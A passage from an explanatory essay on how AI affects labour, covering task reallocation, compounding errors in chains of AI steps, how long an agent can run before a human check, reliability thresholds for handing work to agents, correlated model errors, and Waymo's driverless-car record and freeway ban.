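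Weaving supports the claim that remaining tasks can gain value, but not because weavers could focus longer on each yard. Each yard took less of their time, so they made many more. Employment survived only because sales grew enormously. With 98 percent less labour per yard, mills had to sell fifty times as much cloth to employ the same number of weavers. Bessen's claim that weaving jobs grew covers only factories, so it leaves out people who had woven by hand at home.

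Bessen and colleagues looked for modern evidence in online job advertisements. They treated a "spike", a sharp increase in the share of software developers in a firm's hiring, as a sign that the firm was building its own systems. They then compared changes in these firms' advertisements with those of other firms, allowing for outsourcing, local labour markets, changes of management and shocks to demand and productivity.

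After a spike, firms asked for more skills of every kind, including social ones, whether or not the job required a degree. They also offered most groups of workers higher pay for otherwise similar jobs. The researchers found some displacement in manual jobs. Across all job advertisements, spending on in-house software accounted for most of the tendency of high-paying firms to ask for more skilled workers. This tendency resembles the matching in Kremer's model.

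The breadth of the effect is hard to explain if technology simply favours graduates or only removes work. Successful firms sharing their profits with staff could explain higher pay, but would not by itself explain why they ask for more skills. Still, job advertisements record what employers want and do not show how well people do the work or how they spend the day. Hiring developers is also only a rough sign of automation, since new software can create tasks as well as remove them.

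### Exposure in a few tasks or across the whole job

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, 2025) tests more closely whether workers move to other tasks. It uses text analysis to measure how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning in different firms and years between 2010 and 2023. In its model, the effect on labour demand depends on only two numbers, the average exposure of a worker's tasks and how unevenly that exposure is spread across them.

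Suppose two jobs each have five tasks. In one, AI can do all of two tasks and no part of the other three. In the other, AI can do 40 percent of every task. An ordinary exposure index scores both jobs at 0.4, but only the first worker can move to tasks where AI cannot do any of the work.

Hampole and colleagues found the pattern that this reasoning predicts. Labour demand fell as average exposure rose, but for a given average, demand was higher when exposure was concentrated in fewer tasks. Firms may adopt AI because their business is already changing, so the researchers relied on differences in earlier hiring practices that affected how readily firms could adopt it. The overall effect on employment was small. Exposed occupations shrank relative to others, but firms that became more productive hired more people in general.

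This is probably the strongest evidence that reallocation matters outside a laboratory or a single chain of shops. It does not show that task qualities multiply, because workers can also reallocate their time when tasks are separable, as when a gardener who no longer has to mow five lawns moves on to others. The researchers inferred from labour demand that workers had changed how they spent their hours, but did not observe this directly. Their data end in 2023, when firms had barely begun to use the language models that now do whole pieces of office work, so the share of jobs with untouched tasks may have shrunk since.

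### Entry-level workers and layoffs

The difference between concentrated and spread-out exposure may help explain why young workers seem to be doing worse. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, describes two jobs he held at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. As a junior staffer in the 1990s he tracked data, drafted reports and wrote memos. He thinks AI directed by senior colleagues could now do 95 percent of that job. As chair from 2013 to 2017 he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists, which AI could not do for him.

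Furman believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers' staff of 35 did under him. He expects far smaller cuts at the National Economic Council, which hires similar people but has them run meetings and build coalitions. Exposure scores for "economist" would not reflect that difference. This is one experienced manager's judgement, and he says he may be wrong.

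In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist them.

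Differences in tasks could explain these results, because young and older workers in the same occupation share an exposure score but often do different work. This explanation also fits Autor and Thompson's expertise model, if machines took over the simpler tasks and left those that need experience. But the payroll records do not list tasks. Firms that want to shrink usually stop hiring before they dismiss people, which hurts young workers first whatever the reason for shrinking. In November 2026, Furman wrote that he saw very difficult issues "at least in certain pockets of the labor market".

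Companies have blamed few layoffs on AI so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

The count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. It may also leave a junior post empty without mentioning AI. If most of the adjustment happens through hiring, as the payroll study suggests, a count of layoffs will miss it.

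### What a decisive test would need

None of these studies measures both how the same workers spend their time and how good their work is before and after a machine takes over one of their tasks. Gong and Png's supermarket experiment comes closest, but it measured speed and lasted 38 days. The table, which assumes that the machine does its task as well as the worker did, shows why researchers need several measurements at once.

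| What happens to the freed time | Staff time per unit on the remaining tasks | Quality of those tasks | Units per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker takes more care (focus) | Rises | Rises | About the same |
| Worker makes more units | About the same | About the same | Rises |
| Worker is less distracted, as at the checkouts | Falls | Same or better | Rises |
| Worker takes it as leisure | About the same | About the same | About the same |

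Pay and employment figures are not enough to tell these rows apart. If a hospital employs the same number of radiologists after adopting AI, they might be writing more careful reports, writing more reports, or working shorter hours.

Radiology would be a good place to run the test, since hospitals already store each scan with the time of the report, and a later biopsy or operation often shows whether the report was right. Researchers could recruit forty hospitals and randomly choose twenty to receive a tool in the first year. For several months before and after, they would log how long radiologists spend on each task and have specialists grade a sample of reports without knowing which hospitals had the tool. In some hospitals they could also hold the number of scans per radiologist fixed. If quality rises only in those hospitals, the focus mechanism is real but will not improve quality in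 hospitals with a backlog.

To learn about employment, researchers would have to follow the hospitals for much longer, because bank tellers' jobs held up for decades before declining. They would also need to track patients who never reach the hospital. Even a well-designed trial of ATMs in bank branches would have missed the customers who later stopped coming in.

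## Chains of AI steps and the cost of checking them

Most of the machines described so far took over one task at a time, while people did the tasks before and after it. An AI system can also do several tasks in a row. An accountant might ask one to collect, sort and total a month's receipts and write a summary. If the accountant then reads only the summary, one check replaces four, but an error at any step can spoil the result.

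### How errors compound

A step is the smallest unit of work in such a sequence. If the AI completes each step correctly with probability p, its per-step reliability, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability p^n. This is Kremer's product of task qualities, with one machine doing all the tasks.

If each step independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, a chain of twenty steps succeeds 36 percent of the time. A chain of a hundred steps succeeds 37 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and 90 percent of the time if each is 99.9 percent reliable. Cutting the error rate per step to a fifth allows a chain about five times as long with the same chance of success.

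Multiplying the success rates of individual steps came fairly close to predicting the results in a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave the model chains of 16 calculations, each starting from the previous answer. They had measured an error rate of 4.9 percent per step, which implies that 44.8 percent of chains should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. The gap could easily be due to chance. But they also found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so the 4.9 percent average may be far off for a particular step.

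### One check for several steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Mert Demirer, John Horton, Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Peyman Shahidi model how a firm should use AI in work made up of several steps. A person can do a step by hand (a manual step) or have the AI do it and check the output (an augmented step). The firm can also have the AI do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last output. This run is called an AI chain, and every step before the last is automated. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, asks the AI to do the data search, analysis and draft report in one request, checks the draft, and presents the findings in person.

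If the check finds a fault, the AI starts the chain again. A chain that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, and a person has to check each attempt. The expected human time is therefore

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last output once, and each q is the AI's probability of success at one step. The AI's own running time costs nothing in the model, as under a flat subscription.

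Suppose a job has three steps, with times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check | AI success rate | AI plus checks, step done alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If a firm considers each step separately and gives it to whoever does it better, a person does the first two steps and AI does the third, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the last output, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 minutes. The chain fails about three times in four, but each failure adds only a four-minute check.

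The AI is bad at step 2, and a person would do that step faster. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for doing them separately. The AI does step 2 only because it lies between step 1 and the check. When all three steps are in one chain, the four-minute check also covers step 1, which would otherwise take a person 25 minutes.

The example assumes that a four-minute check of step 3's output will reveal any error in step 1, which takes 25 minutes to check on its own. Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining can still be worthwhile if each added step lengthens the check a little, but here the chain takes longer than the 35.4-minute arrangement once a sound check takes more than about nine minutes. Chaining suits work where a mistake is easy to see at the end, as when a program fails its tests. It is much less suited to a legal brief, because a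 false citation looks real until somebody looks it up.

### The same steps in a different order

In a second example, a job has two steps that the AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The first two each take 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and the AI succeeds at them 70 percent of the time. The other two each take 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and it succeeds at them 30 percent of the time.

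Giving the AI a single step never saves time, since even a good step would take 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 minutes with checks. If good and bad steps alternate, every chain includes a bad step and no chain saves time, so people do all four steps by hand in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are consecutive, the AI can do both in 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of the 16 they take by hand, and the whole job takes 24.2 minutes.

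An exposure index would give the two jobs the same score. If the steps are in their current order only out of habit, a firm could get the saving by rearranging them, even if the AI doesn't improve.

Demirer and colleagues define a workflow's fragmentation index as its average cost under a planner who knows in advance which steps the AI will get right at the first attempt. The planner puts each unbroken stretch of successes under one check, or has people do the stretch if that is cheaper, and handles every other step separately. If a check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum of the products of neighbouring success rates, q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ and so on, and a higher sum means a lower index.

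In a workflow of four steps with success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, each taking two units by hand, the sum is 1.17 in that order and 0.81 if high and low rates alternate. The index is therefore 4.25 in the first case and 4.61 in the second. The firm's true minimum costs are 5.2 and 6.1, so the index ranks the two arrangements correctly but understates the difference. Under the same assumptions about time, Demirer and colleagues prove that the index always lies between a quarter and five quarters of the minimum cost. This guarantees the right ranking of two workflows only when one index is more than five times the other.

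### How long an unchecked run should be

Suppose a check takes c minutes however long the run is, every step has the same reliability p, and the AI repeats the whole run after a failed check. A run of k steps then takes c ÷ p^k minutes of human time, which is

c ÷ (k × p^k)

for each step. Lengthening the run from k steps to k + 1 saves time as long as (k + 1) × p is greater than k, or in other words as long as k is less than p ÷ (1 − p). The best run is therefore about 1 ÷ (1 − p) steps long, which is roughly 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent.

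Runs of those lengths succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Even so, checking only at the end of each run takes a person far less work than checking every step. When each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, runs of 20 steps need 0.14 checks per completed step, compared with 1.05 when a person checks every step. When each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, runs of 100 steps need 0.027 checks per completed step.

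Making runs too short wastes less human time than making them too long. When each step has a 95 percent chance of success, runs of ten take 20 percent more human time than runs of twenty, and runs of forty take 39 percent more. A simple rule from the proofs in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* is to keep adding steps while the chain still has at least an even chance of success. At 95 percent per step, the rule gives runs of thirteen, which take about 7 percent more human time than the best length.

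The length of the whole job doesn't appear in the formula. Sobel (1992), in *How to Count to One Thousand*, found the same for a person counting a thousand one-dollar bills who sometimes loses count and has to start again. The counter should put the bills aside in small stacks, and the best stack size depends on how often the counter slips, whether the total is a thousand or a million. By Sobel's formula, a counter who slips once in a hundred bills should make stacks of about 14. The stacks are much smaller than a hundred because a check takes little time, since it only means counting one more stack.

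Running the AI also costs something, and a longer run usually takes longer to read. Let each check have a fixed cost F, and let each step in the run add s, which covers both the AI's running cost and the extra reading. The cost per step becomes (s + F ÷ k) ÷ p^k. Zhao and colleagues solved this problem for the case where s is the running cost alone. Writing r for F ÷ s and b for −ln p, which is close to the error rate, the best run length is

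½ × (√(r² + 4r/b) − r)

| Fixed cost of a check, relative to the added cost per step | Best run at 95% per step | Best run at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 17 | 62 |
| Very large | 20 | 100 |

The last row shows the constant-check rule. At the other extreme, if a check has no fixed overhead and reading forty steps takes forty times as long as reading one, the best run is a single step and chaining saves nothing. So the number of steps a firm should let an AI run before a check depends as much on how people check as on how reliable the AI is.

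Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra's 16-step calculations, using a program as a perfect checker and counting each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the checking intervals they tried, the best were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had forecast. Few real jobs have a perfect automatic checker, so the test supports the formula's arithmetic more than its assumptions about checking.

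In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) timed 48 participants as they supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and each had an assumed reliability of 87.5, 91 or 93 percent per step. If checking time were constant, one check at the end would be best for all three tasks. But participants finished 13.5 percent sooner, in 229 seconds instead of 265, when the agent also stopped for checks along the way at points chosen by a scheduling model.

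The constant-check rule leaves out two factors that explain most of this. Participants spent 38 percent less time on each check when they had fewer steps to review. Waiting for the agent to work also took up 78 percent of the total time, so having it redo twelve steps was slow even though nobody was reading.

Almost all of the time saved came from runs with early errors. The extra checks cut total time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. The average saving is probably too high for ordinary use, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the assumed reliabilities, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and extra checks would only lengthen them.

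### Why better AI pays off in jumps

A firm has a limited number of ways to arrange its steps, so a small improvement in AI usually doesn't change which one it chooses. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps. One takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 minutes to check, and the other takes 8 minutes by hand and 4 minutes to check. If α is the general quality of AI, the AI succeeds at the 8-minute step with probability α and at the harder 6-minute step with probability α^11.

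Below an α of 0.50, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.50 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above 0.92, the AI does both steps as one chain. Raising α from 0.50 to 0.92 saves 3.7 minutes, and raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves another 6.3.

Further progress saves much more time once the firm switches to the chain, though the switch itself causes no sudden drop. Raising α by 0.01 saves about 3 seconds just below the switch and about 80 just above it, because the improvement now applies to both steps and spares the firm the manual one.

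Gans and Goldfarb's bundled adoption also produces sudden change, but there it comes from a worker moving hours to other tasks, while here it comes from AI steps sharing a check. Demirer and colleagues suggest that their result explains the productivity J-curve, in which a major technology adds little at first and much more once firms have reorganised around it. That seems plausible for a single workflow, but thousands of workflows across an economy would reach their switching points at different times, so total productivity could rise quite smoothly.

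### Evidence from occupations and business processes

If chaining matters, AI should do adjacent steps in a workflow more often than chance would produce. Demirer and colleagues tested this in two datasets, one of which is the O\*NET catalogue of occupations. They took human ratings of which tasks AI could do from *GPTs are GPTs*, and data on which tasks people use AI for from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

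The other set is the Process Classification Framework, a catalogue of business processes such as procurement and order management. Working groups of practitioners wrote it and listed the steps in the order people perform them. It covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes but has no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match. Only 4 percent of the steps were labeled as done with AI, compared with 13 percent in O\*NET.

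AI steps were clustered. Runs of consecutive AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps 1,000 times within each workflow or swapped steps between similar workflows. Still, an average of 1.45 means that most AI steps had at most one AI neighbour.

The researchers then compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be an AI task if the task just before or after it was one too. The gap shrank to 4 to 6 points when they compared occupations in the same family, or tasks that O\*NET files under the same detailed work activity. In these stricter comparisons, whether a task two places away was an AI task made almost no difference, which fits short chains better than a general tendency of some occupations to use more AI. The business processes had too few comparable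 steps for this test.

The last test was whether workflows use less AI when their AI-suitable steps are scattered than when the same share of steps is clustered. In the business processes, workflows whose AI-suitable steps were one standard deviation more scattered had a share of AI steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. The O\*NET estimates had the same sign but were close to zero and not statistically significant.

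Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the orderings, since practitioners recorded those for the business processes and a language model guessed the others. That may be right, but the business processes gave the stronger result despite having weaker AI labels, which are far fewer and borrowed from another catalogue.

The main weakness of the O\*NET results is that a language model guessed the order of the tasks. The researchers' conclusions held when they tried ten other prompts and when they dropped tasks that people rarely perform. When they had the model reorder processes whose true order they knew, it recovered much of that order. But the model may still tend to put similar tasks side by side. If it places "write the report" next to "edit the report", AI tasks will cluster because AI is good at both, even if nobody chains them. Shuffling the order also separates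 such pairs, so we can't distinguish this bias from chaining by comparing the results with shuffled workflows.

The usage data also show which tasks people bring to a chatbot, but not where they check its work. Someone who asks for an analysis on Monday and a report on Tuesday, and reads both carefully, looks the same in these data as someone who reads only the report. The researchers describe their findings as associations, not causal effects. Logs from AI agents that record each point where a person stepped in would be a much better test.

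### The most reliable worker goes last

Kremer also considered a variant of the O-ring model in which work is done in sequence and workers stop working on an item when they notice it is defective. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the result was acceptable. A mistake in the face wastes more than a mistake in preparing the canvas, because it also ruins the assistants' work.

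Suppose an item is worth $10 after an early stage and $100 after a late one, and two workers have success rates of 0.99 and 0.90. Swapping the better worker from the early stage to the late one gains 0.09 × $100 = $9 at the late stage and loses 0.09 × $10 = $0.90 at the early one. Competition among firms will therefore put the most reliable workers in the late stages. Pay also rises more steeply with skill in those stages, because a percentage point of reliability is worth $1 at the late stage and only 10 cents at the early one.

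The order of the workers changes how much labour is wasted, but not the share of items that survive every stage. In a ten-stage process where each attempt takes an hour, nine workers might succeed with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.90. A finished item then takes 10.7 hours of work on average if the least accurate worker goes first, and 11.6 if that worker goes last. Sobel also put the least accurate workers first for a team that has to start again after each mistake. Among equally accurate workers, he put the fastest first, because the team repeats the first step most often.

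An AI chain with a person at its end resembles this arrangement, but the person is there because one check at that point can cover every earlier step. Nobody inspects the work inside the chain, so a mistake at the first step wastes as much as a mistake at the last. The chain's chance of success is the product of the steps' success rates, which is the same in any order. A firm with one excellent AI model and several cheaper ones therefore gains nothing by saving the excellent one for the last step, unless it also adds checks along the way.

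Kremer's argument applies to the person who checks the AI's work. The chain model assumes that checks never fail, but a real checker sometimes accepts bad work, which puts the value of all the earlier steps at risk. Careful checking should therefore be worth more as chains get longer.

Demirer and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result for pay. When they let firms redesign jobs, they assume that a wage depends on the skills a job requires, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. Handing more steps to the AI can then lower the wage for the human job. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a person who could not have done the earlier steps can still judge the result. For example, almost anybody can see that the accountant's summary is badly written, but noticing that a large receipt is missing takes knowledge of the business.

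## How reliable an AI agent must be to take over a whole chain

In the chains described so far, a person did some of the steps or read the last output. In a handover, a firm gives an AI agent the whole chain and leaves no human work inside it, though a person or a program may still check the finished result. The reliability an agent needs for a handover depends on what the person costs, how much damage an error does and how many errors the check catches, so no single figure, such as 95 or 99 percent, fits every chain.

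### The handover rule

Let P be the probability that the agent completes the chain correctly, c the cost of one attempt, v the cost of one check, d the share of errors that the check catches before they do any damage, and L the loss from an uncaught error.

Every attempt costs c + v. With probability (1 − P)(1 − d) it ends in an uncaught error, which costs L. With probability (1 − P)d it ends in a caught error, and the firm starts again and faces the same expected cost as before. If C is that expected cost, then

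C = c + v + (1 − P)(1 − d)L + (1 − P)d × C

and solving for C gives

C = (c + v + (1 − P)(1 − d)L) ÷ (1 − (1 − P)d)

The firm should compare C with H, which is what a person costs plus the expected loss from that person's own errors. The handover pays if C is less than H, or in other words if

P > 1 − (H − c − v) ÷ ((1 − d)L + dH)

Suppose an attempt costs 1, a check costs 10 and an uncaught error costs 1,000. A person does the work for 100 and gets it right 98 percent of the time, so the expected cost of using a person, H, is 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 120. To match H, the agent needs a success rate of about 89 percent if the check catches no errors, but only about 48 percent if it catches nine in ten. The table also shows the same job when an uncaught error costs 100,000, which raises H to 2,100.

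| Share of errors caught | P needed if an error costs 1,000 | P needed if an error costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 97.9% |
| Half | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Nine in ten | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| 99 in 100 | 15.4% | 32.2% |

In a chain of twenty steps with independent errors, the lowest figure in the table corresponds to 91 percent reliability per step and the highest to 99.9 percent.

An agent that fails more than half the time can be worth using because a failed attempt costs only 11. But the firm's customers may be unhappy, because at the 48 percent threshold about one delivered result in ten is wrong, compared with one in fifty from the person. The firm breaks even there because it saves as much on labour as it loses through errors, so L has to include all the damage, whoever suffers it. In O-ring production that includes the other work in the product that the error spoils, so L is higher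 when the rest of the product is better.

When the loss is large, the person's pay hardly affects how reliable an unchecked agent must be. At a loss of 100,000, the person's errors cost 2,000 on average and the pay is only 100, so the agent has to be almost as reliable as the person. It never has to be more reliable, as long as it is cheaper and its errors do the same damage.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the closest published parallel, adds up the costs of the AI, of checking its work and of having a worker redo the errors found. It also treats how thoroughly to check as a choice. A quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest takes recomputation or an expert. Suppose the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the firm can buy a check that catches 50 percent of errors for 2, 90 percent for 10 or 99 percent for 60. If an error costs 1,000, the expected costs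 with these checks are 114, 38 and 79, so the middle check is best. If an error costs 100,000, they are about 11,100, 2,450 and 325, and only the most expensive check makes the agent cheaper than the person.

### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. The chance is often lower, because the cause of the first failure is still there. The agent may have misread the instructions or lack a fact the job depends on.

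Suppose the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, the check catches nine errors in ten, and an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000. If attempts are independent, the expected cost is 38. If the agent instead always succeeds on 80 percent of jobs and always fails on the other 20 percent, the expected cost is 231, nearly twice the cost of the person. The firm retries each job that the agent can't do until the check passes it, which takes ten attempts on average, and the work that passes is still wrong.

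The firm can avoid this by giving the job to a person after the first caught error. The expected cost is then 53. The thresholds in the table don't change either, because at the threshold another attempt and a person cost the same. So correlated errors mostly reduce what a firm saves with a good agent, provided the firm stops retrying in time and still has somebody who can do the whole job. The formula doesn't include the cost of keeping that person on call, and the jobs the agent fails at may also be the hardest for people.

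*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests different rules for releasing an AI's answers to questions. When the system released any answer that scored at least 0.90, allowing a second attempt raised the share of questions the AI handled from 32 to 63 percent, and the error rate among released answers from 13.5 to 14.4 percent. This implies that about 15 percent of the answers released at the second attempt were wrong. When the system required a perfect score and allowed up to ten attempts, only 1.5 percent of released answers were wrong. Of the 238 answers that first reached a perfect score on a retry, two were wrong. In this experiment, the error rate depended far more on the strictness of the check than on the number of attempts.

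Firms can also ask several models and take the majority answer. If three models are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time, the same as a single model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the gain from voting as shrinking between these two cases as the errors become more correlated. It places one well-known success, a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling several answers, nearer the independent case.

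Other evidence suggests that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, the figure was more than 99 percent. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different developers.

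A majority vote among models can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 percent of legal questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of the gap. But models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and no way of counting votes can fix that. Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on a benchmark where the chosen groups also gave slightly fewer right answers and left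 more questions unanswered.

The same problem lowers d when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and the grader overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. A firm that buys its agent and its checker from one supplier should therefore test how many of the agent's errors the checker finds, using cases with known answers.

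### Mistakes the agent can repair and actions it cannot undo

Multiplying per-step success rates, as in the last section, assumes that any wrong step makes the whole chain fail. But a coding agent that runs its program and sees it crash can find and fix the fault. If the agent fixes half of its errors in time, the earlier chain of twenty steps at 95 percent each succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 36 percent. If it fixes four fifths, the chain succeeds 82 percent of the time.

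It is therefore better to measure P on whole chains than to calculate it from single steps, though this takes many runs when the required reliability is high. To be 90 percent confident that an agent fails less than 2 percent of the time, a firm needs 114 checked runs in a row with no failure. For a failure rate below one in a thousand, it needs about 2,300. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* makes the related point that an organisation may lack the expert evaluations needed to approve a policy under a strict standard, even when the policy's observed error rate is low.

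Checks and repairs don't help after an action that nobody can reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists how hard an outcome is to check and whether it can be undone among the task features that matter for delegation. In the handover rule, both affect d, which counts only errors caught in time. If an agent pays an invoice and the accountant reads the file afterwards, the accountant may find nine errors in ten, but the money has already gone, so d is close to zero. In the first example, this raises the threshold from 48 percent back to 89 percent. Doing the same check just before the payment lowers the threshold again.

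### A million steps without an error

If the steps are small enough, a firm can correct errors inside the chain without any human check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, so a model that got 99.9 percent of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

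Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

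1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

With p at 99 percent and a lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million moves, so the whole puzzle comes out right 99 percent of the time. This takes about four calls per move. With p at 90 percent, a lead of eight votes gives a 98 percent chance of finishing without an error and takes about ten calls per move. The lead a chain needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, so very long chains do not need many more calls per step.

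The work must be split this finely because votes count only if the answers match. At 99 percent accuracy per move, two agents that each make one move will usually agree, but two that each make a thousand moves will almost never produce the same list. By the paper's formulas, assigning a thousand moves to each agent would cost about 17,000 times as much as assigning one.

The system also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), without trying to extract an answer from it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. The discards barely changed the average error rate, but they reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, the kind of correlated error that makes voting fail. One move still took eighteen rounds of voting,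 but the system finished the puzzle with no errors.

Few ordinary jobs meet the conditions that made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to solve the puzzle. Everything relevant to a move fit in a few lines. Each step had one right move, so a program could match the votes and the researchers could measure p in advance. The right answer was also more common than any wrong one at every step. If a model picks the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time at some step and the right answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes gets that step right 23 percent of the time and requiring a lead of ten gets it right 2 percent of the time, so more voting makes the result worse. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step like this can make a long task fail.

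A lawyer's brief has many acceptable versions of each paragraph, and whether a paragraph is good depends on the rest of the brief. Conventional software can often already do the jobs that break down into tiny steps with one right answer each, as it can this puzzle. The researchers concede this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a very long plan. They also got promising early results multiplying large numbers with a version of the method that works out its own steps. The method looks most useful for the parts of a job that resemble data entry, such as copying thousands of figures from scanned forms.

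### What driverless cars have had to prove

Under the handover rule, a cheap agent never needs to be more reliable than the person it replaces, but firms and regulators often ask for greater reliability. Driverless taxis are the best case for studying why, because the car has taken over the whole chain of driving tasks and measured accident records exist for both driverless cars and human drivers.

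Waymo, a driverless-car company, reports that its cars drove 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. These are the company's own comparisons, but outside research also found large reductions. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports an injury-crash rate 81 percent below that of human drivers, and a rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68 percent below. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's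 cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the average driver.

California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated similar incidents. Nobody was hurt. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The company also stopped freeway driving elsewhere and recalled its software twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police officers directing traffic.

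The safety record is little evidence that the ban was an overreaction, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. An average over all trips can also hide a situation in which the agent keeps failing, and a firm or regulator that knows of one should apply the rule to it separately. California did roughly this when it closed the freeways to Waymo but let the cars keep driving on city streets.

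Driverless cars also share faults. When a human driver misreads a row of traffic cones, other drivers are no more likely to make the same mistake that day. Waymo's cars all run the same driving system, and the November recalls covered all 4,488 of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Suppose each car has a one in 10,000 chance of a bad failure each day. If failures are independent, the fleet has one about every two days. If they all come from one shared fault, the fleet has none for 27 years on average and then nearly 4,500 at once. The expected number is the same, but a city's hospitals or an insurer's reserves could cope with the first pattern and not the second. The formula includes only the average loss, so it understates the harm a shared fault can do.

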